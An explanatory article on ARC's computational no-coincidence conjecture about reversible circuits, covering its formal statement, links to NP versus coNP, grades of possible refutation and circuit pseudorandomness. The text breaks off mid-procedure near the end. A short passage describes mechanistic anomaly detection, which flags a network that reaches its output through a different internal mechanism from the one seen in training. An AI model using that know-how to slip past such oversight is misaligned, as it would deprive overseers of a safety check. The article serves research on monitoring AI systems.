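# What a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture would mean for interpretability

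## The conjecture and the kind of explanation it promises

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in theoretical computer science. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on keeping future AI systems in line with human interests, published it in February 2025. It concerns circuits, the networks of simple logic gates that computer scientists use as a general model of computation. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a circuit has a property too improbable to be due to luck, then there is a short explanation of why it does, which a computer can check quickly. As of December 2026, no proof or refutation has appeared.

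ARC is mainly interested in neural networks. A trained network is also a computation with a very improbable property, since it does well at a task that it would fail with almost any random choice of parameters. If the conjecture were false, some circuits would have striking properties that no short account explains, which would raise the question of whether neural networks can still be explained.

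Interpretability is the field that tries to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, define it as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, beyond watching its outputs. People design the training procedure, but what comes out of it is a very long list of numbers (the weights) that nobody picked by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies the internal machinery. Much of it descends from a research programme of 2020 under the name "Circuits", which treated networks as human-readable features joined up by algorithms a person could follow. (Those circuits are pieces of neural networks. The circuits in the conjecture consist of logic gates.)

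Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic orientation, which looks for interventions that help with particular safety tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. The ambitious orientation only makes sense if a complete account exists. ARC believes a version of this, and the conjecture is its attempt to state that belief precisely enough to prove or refute.

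### Gowers's principle

The belief comes from mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) asks why mathematicians are almost certain of some things nobody has proved. One of his examples is the claim that π is a normal number, which means that in the long run each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody knows how to prove this, and nobody has even ruled out that the digits of π are all 0s and 1s from some point onwards.

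Gowers argues for it in two steps. First, if π had a bias towards some digit, there would have to be a reason. Second, nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that showed up within the first million digits, but people have computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding one. The first step rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if an apparent "outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

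A coincidence must be very unlikely to count as "outrageous". The first 800 digits of π include six 9s in a row, which had less than a one in a thousand chance of happening so early, and Gowers finds this surprising, but not enough to need an explanation. A better example is e^(π√163), which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, less than a trillionth away from a whole number. Number theorists can explain this by writing it as a series that begins with two whole numbers, 640320³ and 744, and whose later terms are all tiny.

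Gowers limits the principle to natural statements, meaning roughly those that don't depend on arbitrary constants. His only justification is that experience keeps confirming it, which he says he finds rather mysterious.

A "reason" in this sense need not be a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), an earlier ARC paper, describes this kind of reasoning and calls it a heuristic argument. Take twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N. If you know nothing about how the primality of x bears on the primality of x + 2, you treat the two as independent, multiply their probabilities, and expect about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This is a best guess, which a newly noticed correlation can overturn. For example, the same steps predict just as many pairs of primes that differ by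 1, until you notice that one number in every such pair is even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%. A proof has to rule out every hidden correlation, while a heuristic argument only has to account for the ones somebody has noticed. Heuristic arguments are therefore much easier to find, which is why ARC thinks they might exist for things as messy as neural networks.

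### The conjecture in full

In a reversible circuit, every gate is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The whole circuit is then one-to-one too, so it shuffles its possible inputs. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* defines an improbable property, P, for reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if it never sends an input that ends in n zeros to an output that ends in n zeros.

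According to the conjecture there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of what it reads). V reads a circuit and a string of bits called the advice, and either accepts or rejects. Two things hold of it:

- Completeness: for every circuit with property P, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes V accept.
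- Soundness: for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

ARC suggests defining a random circuit as one with n² layers of gates. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies to each group a gate picked at random from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. ARC doubts that the details matter much, provided the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well.

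The difficulty is in satisfying both conditions at once. Either alone is trivial, because a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

The easiest example of a circuit with property P is a row of 3n NOT gates, one on each wire, which flips every bit. The explanation for why P holds is that any input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n ones. The advice could point to the last n wires, and V could check that each passes through one NOT gate and nothing else.

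V can't replace the advice with tests on random inputs, because inputs that break property P are usually too rare to find that way. In a typical random circuit, only about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs ending in n zeros breaks P, so for n = 100 a tester would need something like 10³⁰ tries to find one. In an earlier draft of the conjecture, ARC considered circuits with a single output bit and took "always outputs 1" as the surprising property, but then saw that a verifier could run the circuit on a handful of random inputs and accept if it got 1 every time.

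The completeness condition covers every circuit with property P, however contrived. This makes the conjecture much broader than Gowers's position, since his confidence comes from experience with statements that mathematicians found natural enough to study. The conjecture does not specify how to find the advice.

### How improbable property P is

Model the random circuit as a truly random shuffle of all the strings of 3n bits. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n bits left free, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each lands on an output ending in n zeros with a chance of 2⁻ⁿ. Treat these events as independent (which they very nearly are), and the chance that none of them happens is

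(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, the circuit acts on 30 bits. There are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so you'd expect about 1,024 hits. Property P means there are none, and the chance of that is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

This calculation is a heuristic argument, and it is wrong for some circuits, such as the row of NOT gates, which has property P with certainty. These exceptions matter to ARC because P is so unlikely under the random model that any circuit with P probably has some special structure. The conjecture amounts to the claim that polynomial-length advice can always express that structure.

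But a property that is improbable for any one circuit can still be likely to hold for some circuit. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, explains the standard by counting possibilities. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility with a 1% chance of being true, there are about a thousand such possibilities, and around ten of them will be true for no reason. A coincidence calls for an explanation only if it is too unlikely to expect even once among all the candidates.

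By that standard, n = 10 is too small. A circuit of ARC's suggested shape then has 1,000 gates, and the choice of gates alone gives 40,320¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits, or about 10⁴⁶⁰⁵. Even if each has only a 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ chance of having property P, a vast number should have it by luck. At n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and the chance of P is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. The gap widens as n grows, because the length of a circuit's description grows roughly like n³ while the exponent in the improbability grows like 2ⁿ. The lucky circuits at n = 10 don't count against the conjecture, since a verifier can check a million inputs by brute force. The conjecture matters for large n, where brute force is infeasible and no circuit is expected to have P by chance.

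### Why 99% and not 100%

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. Whether two circuits compute the same function is a coNP question, because a single input on which they differ proves that the answer is no. No one knows of a short certificate that works for every pair of equivalent circuits. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) showed that for reversible circuits this question is as hard as any in coNP.

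"Does this circuit have property P?" is also a coNP question, since one offending input proves that it doesn't. ARC shows that it is among the hardest of them. Take any ordinary circuit A with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that changes nothing when A(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z when A(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when A(x) = 1. So the new circuit has property P if and only if A never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is a standard coNP-complete problem. (ARC's footnote has P holding when A is "satisfiable", meaning that A outputs 1 on some input. It should be "unsatisfiable", and the conclusion stands.)

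If soundness had to hold for every circuit without property P, instead of for 99% of random circuits, then any advice V accepted would certify that the circuit has P. Every problem in coNP would then have short certificates for its "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe that NP and coNP are different. ARC's conjecture therefore has to let V accept some circuits without P, up to 1% of random ones.

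That slack lets a verifier be much less strict than a proof checker. It may accept any circuit in which the advice identifies structure that could plausibly bring about P, whether or not P holds, as long as such structure is rare among random circuits. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind have P and others don't, and there may be no further explanation of which do. V has to accept the ones that do, so it will presumably accept all of them when the advice identifies the unchanged bits.

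This example best shows what "explanation" means in the conjecture. Pointing to the idle wires raises the chance that the circuit has property P from e^(−2ⁿ) to better than one in three. This doesn't prove that the circuit has P, but it leaves no outrageous coincidence to explain.

The exact wording of the soundness condition probably matters little. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) uses a slightly weaker version, in which the 99% applies only to circuits that lack P. Hilton considers the two versions equivalent if only a vanishing fraction of random circuits have P, which he thinks is very likely. If the fraction weren't vanishing, he says, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

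### What ARC wants explained, and for whom

In a neural network, the counterpart of property P is low loss. Loss measures how far off the network's predictions are, and a trained network has far lower loss on its training data than a random network does. ARC wants to know which structural properties of the trained network are responsible for the low loss.

Many interpretability researchers do too, but ARC doesn't require the answer to be understandable to people. It thinks it is unsafe to assume that humans will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety, so it would rather pass the explanation to another program that carries out a precisely specified check. One such check is mechanistic anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when a network produces its output through a different internal mechanism from the one that explains its good behavior in training. Another is tail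 risk estimation, which estimates the probability of disastrous outputs too rare for testing to find.

ARC also wants to explain all of a network's performance. Someone who hopes to understand only a few important parts can make simplifying assumptions. One such assumption, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses, is that the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. ARC thinks it probably can't rely on such assumptions, because whatever didn't fit them would go unexplained.

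"Short" means polynomial in the size of the circuit, so the explanation could be many times longer than the circuit itself. ARC suspects that advice of nearly the same length as the circuit would be enough. For a network with a trillion weights, the explanation would be a file that a machine can check in reasonable time but that humans might never understand. ARC also concedes that some verifier could satisfy the conjecture with advice that has no natural reading as a description of structure. The conjecture would then be true as stated, but the idea behind it would remain in doubt.

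In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano contrasts a simulation of billiard balls with GPT-5.6 to illustrate what is missing from our current understanding of AI models. Someone simulating the balls may be surprised to find them bunching on one side of the table, but people have nearly always managed to analyze such surprises until their predictions agreed with the experiment. GPT-5.6 solves a high proportion of randomly generated math problems, but nobody can predict that proportion by analyzing how the model works, so the only way to find it is to run the model and count.

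Christiano thinks ARC's plan depends mainly on two assumptions, that all computational phenomena have good explanations and that finding the explanations for neural networks is tractable. He thinks it very likely that the explanations exist, but puts the chance of being able to find them below one half. The conjecture concerns only their existence, so ARC would still have to find them if it were true. A refutation could remove the grounds for thinking that such explanations always exist.

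ARC's current plans still include the advice string. A reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay on the difficulties of the programme, describes a family of procedures for estimating a quantity, each with its own computing budget. For a quantity chosen at random, such as the behavior of a random network, the procedure should do well without advice. For a highly structured quantity, it needs advice in the form of an argument that explains the structure. ARC has made progress on the random case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that computes the expected loss of wide, untrained networks of a simple type without running them on sample inputs, using substantially less computation than sampling. Trained networks are the structured case, where the plan depends on such explanations existing.

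ARC has said that its belief in its research agenda rests at least partly on its belief in the conjecture, although its staff had not worked directly on the conjecture, which dates from 2023, for some time when ARC published it. ARC writes that it would like to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change research direction. It makes an exception for the case where an error in its formal statement makes the conjecture fail for a reason unrelated to explanations.

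Dunbar and Aaronson, who are outside ARC, read even more into a refutation. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), they propose a neural network version and write that if the conjecture is false, this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. "Common" is a strong word, because a few strange circuits for which no advice works could be enough to refute a universal claim.

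## What would count as a refutation

The conjecture is that a good verifier exists, so a single example would prove it. A refutation has to show that every polynomial-time verifier that accepts at most 1% of random circuits fails to accept some circuits with property P.

This has to happen at infinitely many sizes. If a verifier failed only for n up to 50, its designer could patch it to check all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs whenever n is 50 or less. That could take 2¹⁰⁰ runs of the circuit, which is hopeless in practice, but the patched verifier would still count as polynomial-time because 2¹⁰⁰ is a constant and the definition allows any constant factor.

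If the conjecture must hold for every n, it is false, because it fails at n = 1 whatever verifier is used. At that size, ARC's random circuit is a single gate on three wires, picked from 40,320 one-to-one functions. Of these, 576 have property P because they send all four inputs ending in 0 to the four outputs ending in 1. A complete verifier must accept all 576, which is 1.4% of random circuits and over the 1% limit. But ARC clearly means "for large enough n", and this failure is no reason to change one's mind about neural networks.

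A refutation must find new unexplained circuits for each new verifier, because a circuit can be unexplainable only relative to particular verifiers. For any given circuit with property P, somebody can write a verifier that stores a copy of it and accepts it. Verifiers can also be combined. If two of them each accept at most half a percent of random circuits, a third can read one extra bit of advice that selects which of the two to run. The third verifier then accepts every circuit that either of them accepts, and still accepts at most 1% of random circuits.

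A refutation would show that no polynomial bounds the length of the advice. Every circuit with property P would still have a very long explanation, namely the full list of relevant inputs with their outputs. For n = 100, that list has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ lines.

### A refutation would show that NP and coNP differ

If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, so every circuit with P would have a short certificate that proves it. A verifier that checks these certificates would accept all the circuits with P and no others. It would also be sound because P is rare, which Dunbar and Aaronson support by citing a theorem that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent.

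A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP are different. It would also settle the P versus NP problem, where P is the class of questions that computers can answer quickly, not the property P. If computers could quickly answer every question in NP, they could report the "no" answers as quickly as the "yes" answers, and NP and coNP would be the same. The only exceptions are refutations like the n = 1 case, where too many random circuits have the property.

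*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes speculation that AI might soon solve P versus NP, which was then still open after 55 years. OpenAI and Anthropic had just published competing proofs on VP versus VNP, an algebraic analogue of the problem, so P versus NP may not stay open for decades. Still, a refutation in the near future would more likely be conditional, showing that the conjecture is false if some computational problem is as hard as people think.

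How convincing a conditional refutation would be depends on its assumption. One that assumed only that NP and coNP differ would be nearly as convincing as an unconditional refutation, while one that relied on an assumption invented for the purpose would be much less so.

Proving the conjecture may be harder still. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that some enormous circuit has property P by sheer luck, and this may be impossible even though such luck is wildly implausible. ARC still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works. Neither the lack of a proof nor the lack of a refutation is therefore much evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

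### Why ARC accepts 99% and rejects 100%

It may seem odd that ARC believes the 99% version of the conjecture but rejects the 100% version, which would make NP equal to coNP.

ARC's own hardness proof helps to explain this. Its reversible circuits have property P exactly when an ordinary circuit A never outputs 1. (A reversible circuit can't erase its rough work, which complicates constructions like this. Jordan overcame the same difficulty for circuit equivalence with Barrington's theorem, which turns a logical formula into a series of shuffles of five items. His result covers every gate set that contains the standard Toffoli or Fredkin gate, and ARC's contains both.)

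A verifier that must never be wrong has to determine whether A ever outputs 1, and in general nobody knows a short certificate that it doesn't. The 99% verifier can avoid this question. The advice can show that the circuit computes something on one block of wires and then either flips another block or leaves it alone, and the verifier can accept every circuit of that shape. It will wrongly accept many of them, but they make up a tiny fraction of random circuits. So the circuits that make the exact problem hard have an unusual structure that a verifier can detect. A refutation needs circuits that have property P but no unusual structure that any verifier can detect.

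ARC staff illustrate the general point with random strings. A random string of ten million bits will almost certainly have between 4.99 and 5.01 million 0s and no run of 3,000 bits that alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, though a few strings are exceptions. A verifier could likewise start by counting the types of gates in a circuit and accept at once if the proportions are unusual, but this shortcut is useless if the verifier may make no mistakes.

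De Bona's amplification result is an attempt to determine how far the 1% can shrink. It starts from a verifier V that satisfies the conjecture. A circuit is a false accept if it lacks property P but some advice makes V accept it. Whether a circuit is a false accept is an NP question, because the advice and an input that violates P together certify it. Whether a circuit lacks P is among the hardest NP questions, so an efficient translation can turn any circuit C into a second circuit, f(C), which lacks P exactly when C is a false accept. De Bona's new verifier takes two pieces of advice and accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C).

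A circuit C with property P passes this test because it isn't a false accept, so f(C) also has P and V accepts both. If C is a false accept, then f(C) lacks P, and C passes only if V wrongly accepts f(C) too. Suppose V correctly rejects f(C) for at least a fixed fraction δ of the false accepts. The error rate then falls from 1% to at most (1 − δ) × 1%, and de Bona can repeat the step. With δ = ½, ten rounds reduce it to about 0.001% or less.

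De Bona makes the extra assumption that such a δ exists, which he calls Reduction-Regularity. He finds it reasonable, but it could fail. Translations tend to produce circuits of a recognizable shape, like the ones in ARC's hardness proof, and V might accept every circuit of that shape. V would then be wrong the second time whenever it was wrong the first time, so δ would be zero. De Bona replies that a chain of several translations might remove the shape.

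Amplification also makes the bound on the advice much larger. If the translation squares the size of a circuit, ten rounds multiply the exponent in that bound by 1,024, so the bound is polynomial only in the technical sense. Hilton finds the amplified conjecture plausible with bounds of this kind, and writes that even an amplification without the extra assumption would not significantly lower his confidence in the principle.

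If the running time of amplification grew only in proportion to the number of rounds, however, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. At n = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so halving the error rate some 230,000 times would leave no false accepts. The verifier would then never be wrong, and it would still run in polynomial time. One of Hilton's colleagues inferred this equivalence when de Bona mentioned a stronger assumption that might make amplification this efficient, but thought an easy proof of it unlikely.

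De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. His result offers one way to attack it, which is to refute the amplified version, a stronger claim that should be easier to refute. But that would refute the original conjecture only if Reduction-Regularity were also established.

### Refuting the conjecture without a counterexample

A reader of ARC's post objected that nobody could prove a counterexample. No finite set of circuits can break a polynomial bound, so a counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with property P whose advice grows faster than any polynomial. To establish it, somebody would have to prove that every circuit in the family has property P. But that proof would have a fixed length, and with small changes it could serve as the advice for any circuit in the family.

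The objection holds for families whose members a verifier can recognize. If someone publishes a recipe for making circuits and proves that they all have property P, a verifier can store the recipe and accept any circuit whose advice shows how the recipe produced it, for example by listing the random choices. The verifier remains sound as long as such circuits are rare among random ones.

But a refutation doesn't need such a family. The reply to the objection was that somebody could prove that every verifier misses some circuit with property P without producing the circuit. Mathematicians often prove things this way. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most functions need enormous circuits without identifying a single hard function. He counted how many functions there are and how few of them small circuits can compute.

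Even an exact description of the missing circuit might not help a verifier. Take "the first circuit, in alphabetical order, that has property P but that V rejects whatever the advice". If V is incomplete at some size, this picks out one definite circuit, which has property P by definition. But checking that a given circuit fits the description may require going through exponentially many others, which no polynomial-time verifier can do.

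So a refutation would most likely be a theorem about verifiers, and there might be no strange circuit for interpretability researchers to take apart.

### Five grades of refutation

Refutations could differ greatly in how much they would tell us about AI. It helps to sort them into five grades, by how close they come to the networks that people want to explain:

1. **A flaw in the wording.** The formal statement fails for a reason that has nothing to do with explanations.
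2. **Isolated unexplained circuits.** Every sound verifier misses some circuits with property P, but these may be a tiny minority of the circuits that have it.
3. **Most circuits with P unexplained.** Pick at random among all the circuits of a given size with property P, and every sound verifier misses more than half of them, at infinitely many sizes.
4. **Random-weight networks.** The same is true of neural networks with random weights that happen to have a comparably improbable property.
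5. **Trained networks.** The same is true of networks that owe their improbable property to training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has already run into the first grade of refutation in its own drafts. One problem with the "always outputs 1" version was that deep random circuits with a single output bit mostly ignore their input and give a constant output. If more than 1% of them always output 1, no verifier can be both complete and sound. Wording can also make a conjecture trivially true. The Toffoli gate flips one bit when two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to itself and can never have property P. A verifier that rejects everything would then satisfy the conjecture. ARC avoids this by allowing other gates too. It thinks its final statement is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason,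 and says it would revise the statement if someone found a trick that made it trivial.

Isolated unexplained circuits are enough to refute the conjecture as ARC wrote it, even if most circuits with property P can be explained. Each kind of structure that produces P fixes some of a circuit's gates and leaves the others free. The kinds that fix the fewest gates allow the most circuits, so they should account for most of the circuits with P, and they are probably also among the easiest to describe. If so, unexplained circuits could be vanishingly rare even among circuits with P.

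In *Theory and AI Alignment*, however, Aaronson discusses the conjecture for neural networks and suspects that a network with the improbable property might, by "default", have it for a totally inscrutable reason. That would make the fourth grade true, but he presents it only as a guess.

Dunbar and Aaronson give a formal conjecture to refute for random-weight networks. Most of their paper is about which networks the conjecture makes sense for. They follow two different inputs through a random network and calculate how similar the results are after each layer. In a network of ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, the results become more alike with every layer, so a deep network treats nearly all inputs the same and its behavior on many inputs is no great coincidence. The results become nearly independent exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages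 zero over bell-curve inputs. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve through zero, meets this condition, and so does ReLU with about 0.4 subtracted.

But their final statement seems to have a flaw of the first grade. It concerns tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and the supposedly improbable property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an output with all n entries negative. Each entry is negative half the time, so any one input produces such an output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the expected number of inputs that do is one. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, and a complete verifier must accept them all, so it can't reject 99% of random networks. The version in Aaronson's talk gives the network 2n input bits, which brings the expected number back up to 2ⁿ and makes having no such input as improbable as property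 P. A refutation of the fourth grade would have to refute that version.

Nobody has a formal statement of the conjecture for trained networks. If the improbable property is low average loss, a verifier can test the network on sample inputs, which is the same problem that undermined ARC's "always outputs 1" draft. To be interesting, the statement must forbid the verifier from assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC calls estimates that obey this rule "mechanistic" but has not formally defined the term.

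The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an informal version of the claim. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, extends the no-coincidence principle to any network whose behavior is many standard deviations from what a mechanistic estimate suited to random networks would predict. Under this version, the gap must have a structural reason, and advice that describes the structure should correct the estimate. The fifth grade would mean that most trained networks have gaps that no reasonably short advice can close. Without a definition of "mechanistic", it is hard to see how anyone could prove this, so the evidence would have to come from repeated failures to find such advice.

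A refutation of the third grade is also one of the second, because what is true of most circuits is true of some. But ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits could fail while the versions for neural networks hold, or the reverse, because the networks come from different distributions and the improbable properties are different.

### Advice of nearly linear length

ARC's stronger guess is that the length of the advice grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, apart from logarithmic factors. This guess could be false even if the conjecture is true, for example if some circuits needed advice whose length grew with the square of their size.

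Even if the conjecture is true, the advice it allows could be too long to use, which in practice could matter as much as a refutation. At n = 100, ARC's random circuit has a million gates, and advice that grows with the square of the circuit's size would run to about 10¹² symbols, which is large but manageable. For a network with a trillion weights, it would run to about 10²⁴ symbols, which nobody could store, so the explanations that the conjecture guarantees would be useless for the largest models.

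A proof that the stronger guess is false would still show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a verifier could decide whether a circuit has property P without any advice. The proof would not necessarily show that NP ≠ coNP, because even if those classes were equal, the certificates could be longer than the guess allows.

### The state of the question in December 2026

No one has proved or refuted the conjecture in any of these forms. ARC staff have said that many theoretical computer scientists expect it to be false. Aaronson wrote in December 2025 that he and Dunbar had not managed to answer the question, and that their paper only makes it possible to ask it properly about random networks. According to the ARC researcher, by June 2026 ARC still did not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which structure has to be found and turned into advice. The researcher thinks good toy examples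 would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

A related conjecture was refuted on December 4, 2026. ARC's matching sampling principle is that for any computation with random inputs, some mechanistic estimate of the average output is at least as good as an estimate from sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on the refuted conjecture, a stronger version in which the mechanistic estimate always does strictly better. The squared error of an estimate from t samples shrinks like 1/t, so the total over increasing t grows like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method always keeps its total squared error finite. ARC hoped to use this as a formal stand-in for the undefined word "mechanistic".

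An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture about random oracles, and ARC verified it with the proof checker Lean. In this version, a method's efficiency is measured by how many times it looks up values of a random function. Extending the result to ordinary computation may require assuming that some problem is hard. Hilton and colleagues call the main conjecture "very likely false" and have stopped prioritizing this line of research without waiting for that extension.

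If someone refuted the no-coincidence conjecture on a similar assumption, ARC would probably take it just as seriously, but would also have to check whether the refutation used a loophole. ARC studied the existing counterexample closely enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle but does not refute the matching sampling principle. ARC considers it only slight evidence against the research agenda as a whole.

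Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture. They now regard this as a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. The no-coincidence conjecture is also a formal problem, so any refutation may well come from an AI system.

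## What cryptographic pseudorandomness rules out

A refutation of the conjecture needs circuits that have property P but look like random circuits to a verifier. Cryptographers know how to make structured things look random, which seems to be the skill required. But most cryptography protects against attackers who get no advice, and the verifier in the conjecture gets some.

The basic tool is the pseudorandom generator, an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one. Without the seed, no efficient test can distinguish the output from a truly random string. If the generator stretches 100 bits to 200, at most one 200-bit string in 2¹⁰⁰ is a possible output, but nobody should be able to recognize these strings much faster than by trying every seed.

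A pseudorandom permutation is the corresponding tool for shuffles. A short key selects one shuffle of all the strings of a given length. An efficient tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs can't tell this shuffle from one picked at random from all possible shuffles. In the strong version, the tester can also submit outputs and see which inputs they came from. Engineers design block ciphers, such as the widely used encryption standard AES, to behave like this.

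### How random a random reversible circuit is

Long before he wrote about coincidences, Timothy Gowers studied the permutations computed by random reversible circuits. According to *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024), he was looking for a stand-in for the pseudorandomness of block ciphers. The stand-in is approximate k-wise independence, which means that for any k different inputs, the k outputs of a randomly chosen circuit are distributed almost like k different strings picked at random. The probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two cases.

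In 1996 Gowers proved that random circuits with enough gates have this property. For N wires, his bound on the number of gates grows like N³k³ log(1/ε), as Canetti, Chamon and colleagues report in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*. The 2024 paper reduces this to about Nk log(1/ε), apart from logarithmic factors. The gates have to act on at least three wires, because with two-wire gates every output bit is the XOR of some input bits, possibly flipped, and anyone could work out the shuffle with linear algebra.

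Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, studied circuits with a fixed layout, in which the wires lie side by side, each gate acts on three neighboring wires, and the layers of gates are offset like rows of bricks. They proved that a depth of about Nk², again apart from logarithmic factors, is enough for an error of 2⁻ᴺᵏ. For the conjecture, N is 3n and looking at inputs in pairs means k = 2, so the depth only has to grow in proportion to n to give an error of 2⁻⁶ⁿ. It can't grow more slowly in this layout, because a signal needs a number of layers proportional to n to cross the row.

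The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests random circuits with n² layers and n³ gates, which is more than these theorems require for large n. Unlike the circuits in the theorems, ARC's also rearrange the wires at random in every layer, but this should only improve the mixing.

These results are unconditional theorems, but they fall short of pseudorandomness. An efficient tester can look at any polynomial number of outputs, so k would have to exceed every polynomial to cover all such testers. No family of polynomial-size circuits can be that independent, because there are too few circuits to produce all the combinations of outputs.

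Canetti and colleagues therefore have to assume that random reversible circuits of some polynomial size are strong pseudorandom permutations. They call this Gowers's conjecture, although it is only implicit in his paper, and they know of no result that derives it from standard cryptographic assumptions. The evidence for it is mostly that nobody has found an attack. Gay and colleagues write that all known efficient attacks on block ciphers fail once any four outputs are nearly independent. They also cite an earlier conjecture that, for shuffles built from reversible gates, this much independence with an exponentially small error guarantees pseudorandomness.

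### Property P is rare without any assumption

ARC estimates that a random circuit has property P with probability e^(−2ⁿ) by treating the circuit as a truly random permutation. Real circuits have P more often, because some have structure that produces it. But the conjecture only requires P to be rare, which follows from pairwise independence of the outputs.

An input is a hit if both it and its output end in n zeros. Property P holds exactly when X, the number of hits, is 0. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a hit, so the expected value of X is 2ⁿ.

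The variance of X, the average squared distance from its mean, is at most 2ⁿ. If the hits were independent, it would be 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is just under 2ⁿ. In a shuffle, two inputs can't share an output, so one hit makes the others slightly less likely, which lowers the variance.

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a quantity lies at least a distance d from its mean by the variance divided by d². If there are no hits, X lies 2ⁿ below its mean, so

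Pr(X = 0) ≤ 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ.

At n = 20 this is about one in a million. It is a much weaker bound than e^(−2ⁿ), but from n = 7 onwards it is below the 1% in the conjecture.

The calculation uses at most two inputs at a time, so approximate pairwise independence gives almost the same bound. The variance is a sum over about 2⁴ⁿ pairs of inputs. If the probability for each pair is off by at most ε, the bound rises from 2⁻ⁿ to about 2⁻ⁿ + 2²ⁿε. With the error of 2⁻⁶ⁿ from Gay and colleagues, the extra term is a negligible 2⁻⁴ⁿ.

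A weaker theorem might not be enough. Gay and colleagues also arrange the wires in a square grid, which reduces the depth to roughly the square root of the number of wires but increases the error. For n = 100 and k = 2, that error is about 2⁻³⁵, but the bound is useful only if ε is well below 2⁻²⁰⁰.

Hilton calls the rarity of P "a very weak consequence" of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. This is true only if the conjecture covers testers that can make around 2ⁿ queries. A polynomial-time tester almost never finds a hit, so it couldn't detect if half of all random circuits had none. The argument from pairs avoids this problem.

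### Passing every test from the outside

One can also remove all the hits from a pseudorandom permutation without any efficient tester noticing. The procedure starts with a pseudorandom permutation of the 3n-bit strings whose outputs are also nearly independent four at a time. Whenever an input is a hit, the procedure swaps its output with that of a neighbor, an input with the same first 2n bits but a different ending. If the neighbor's output also ends in n zeros, the procedure tries another neighbor, up to three in total.

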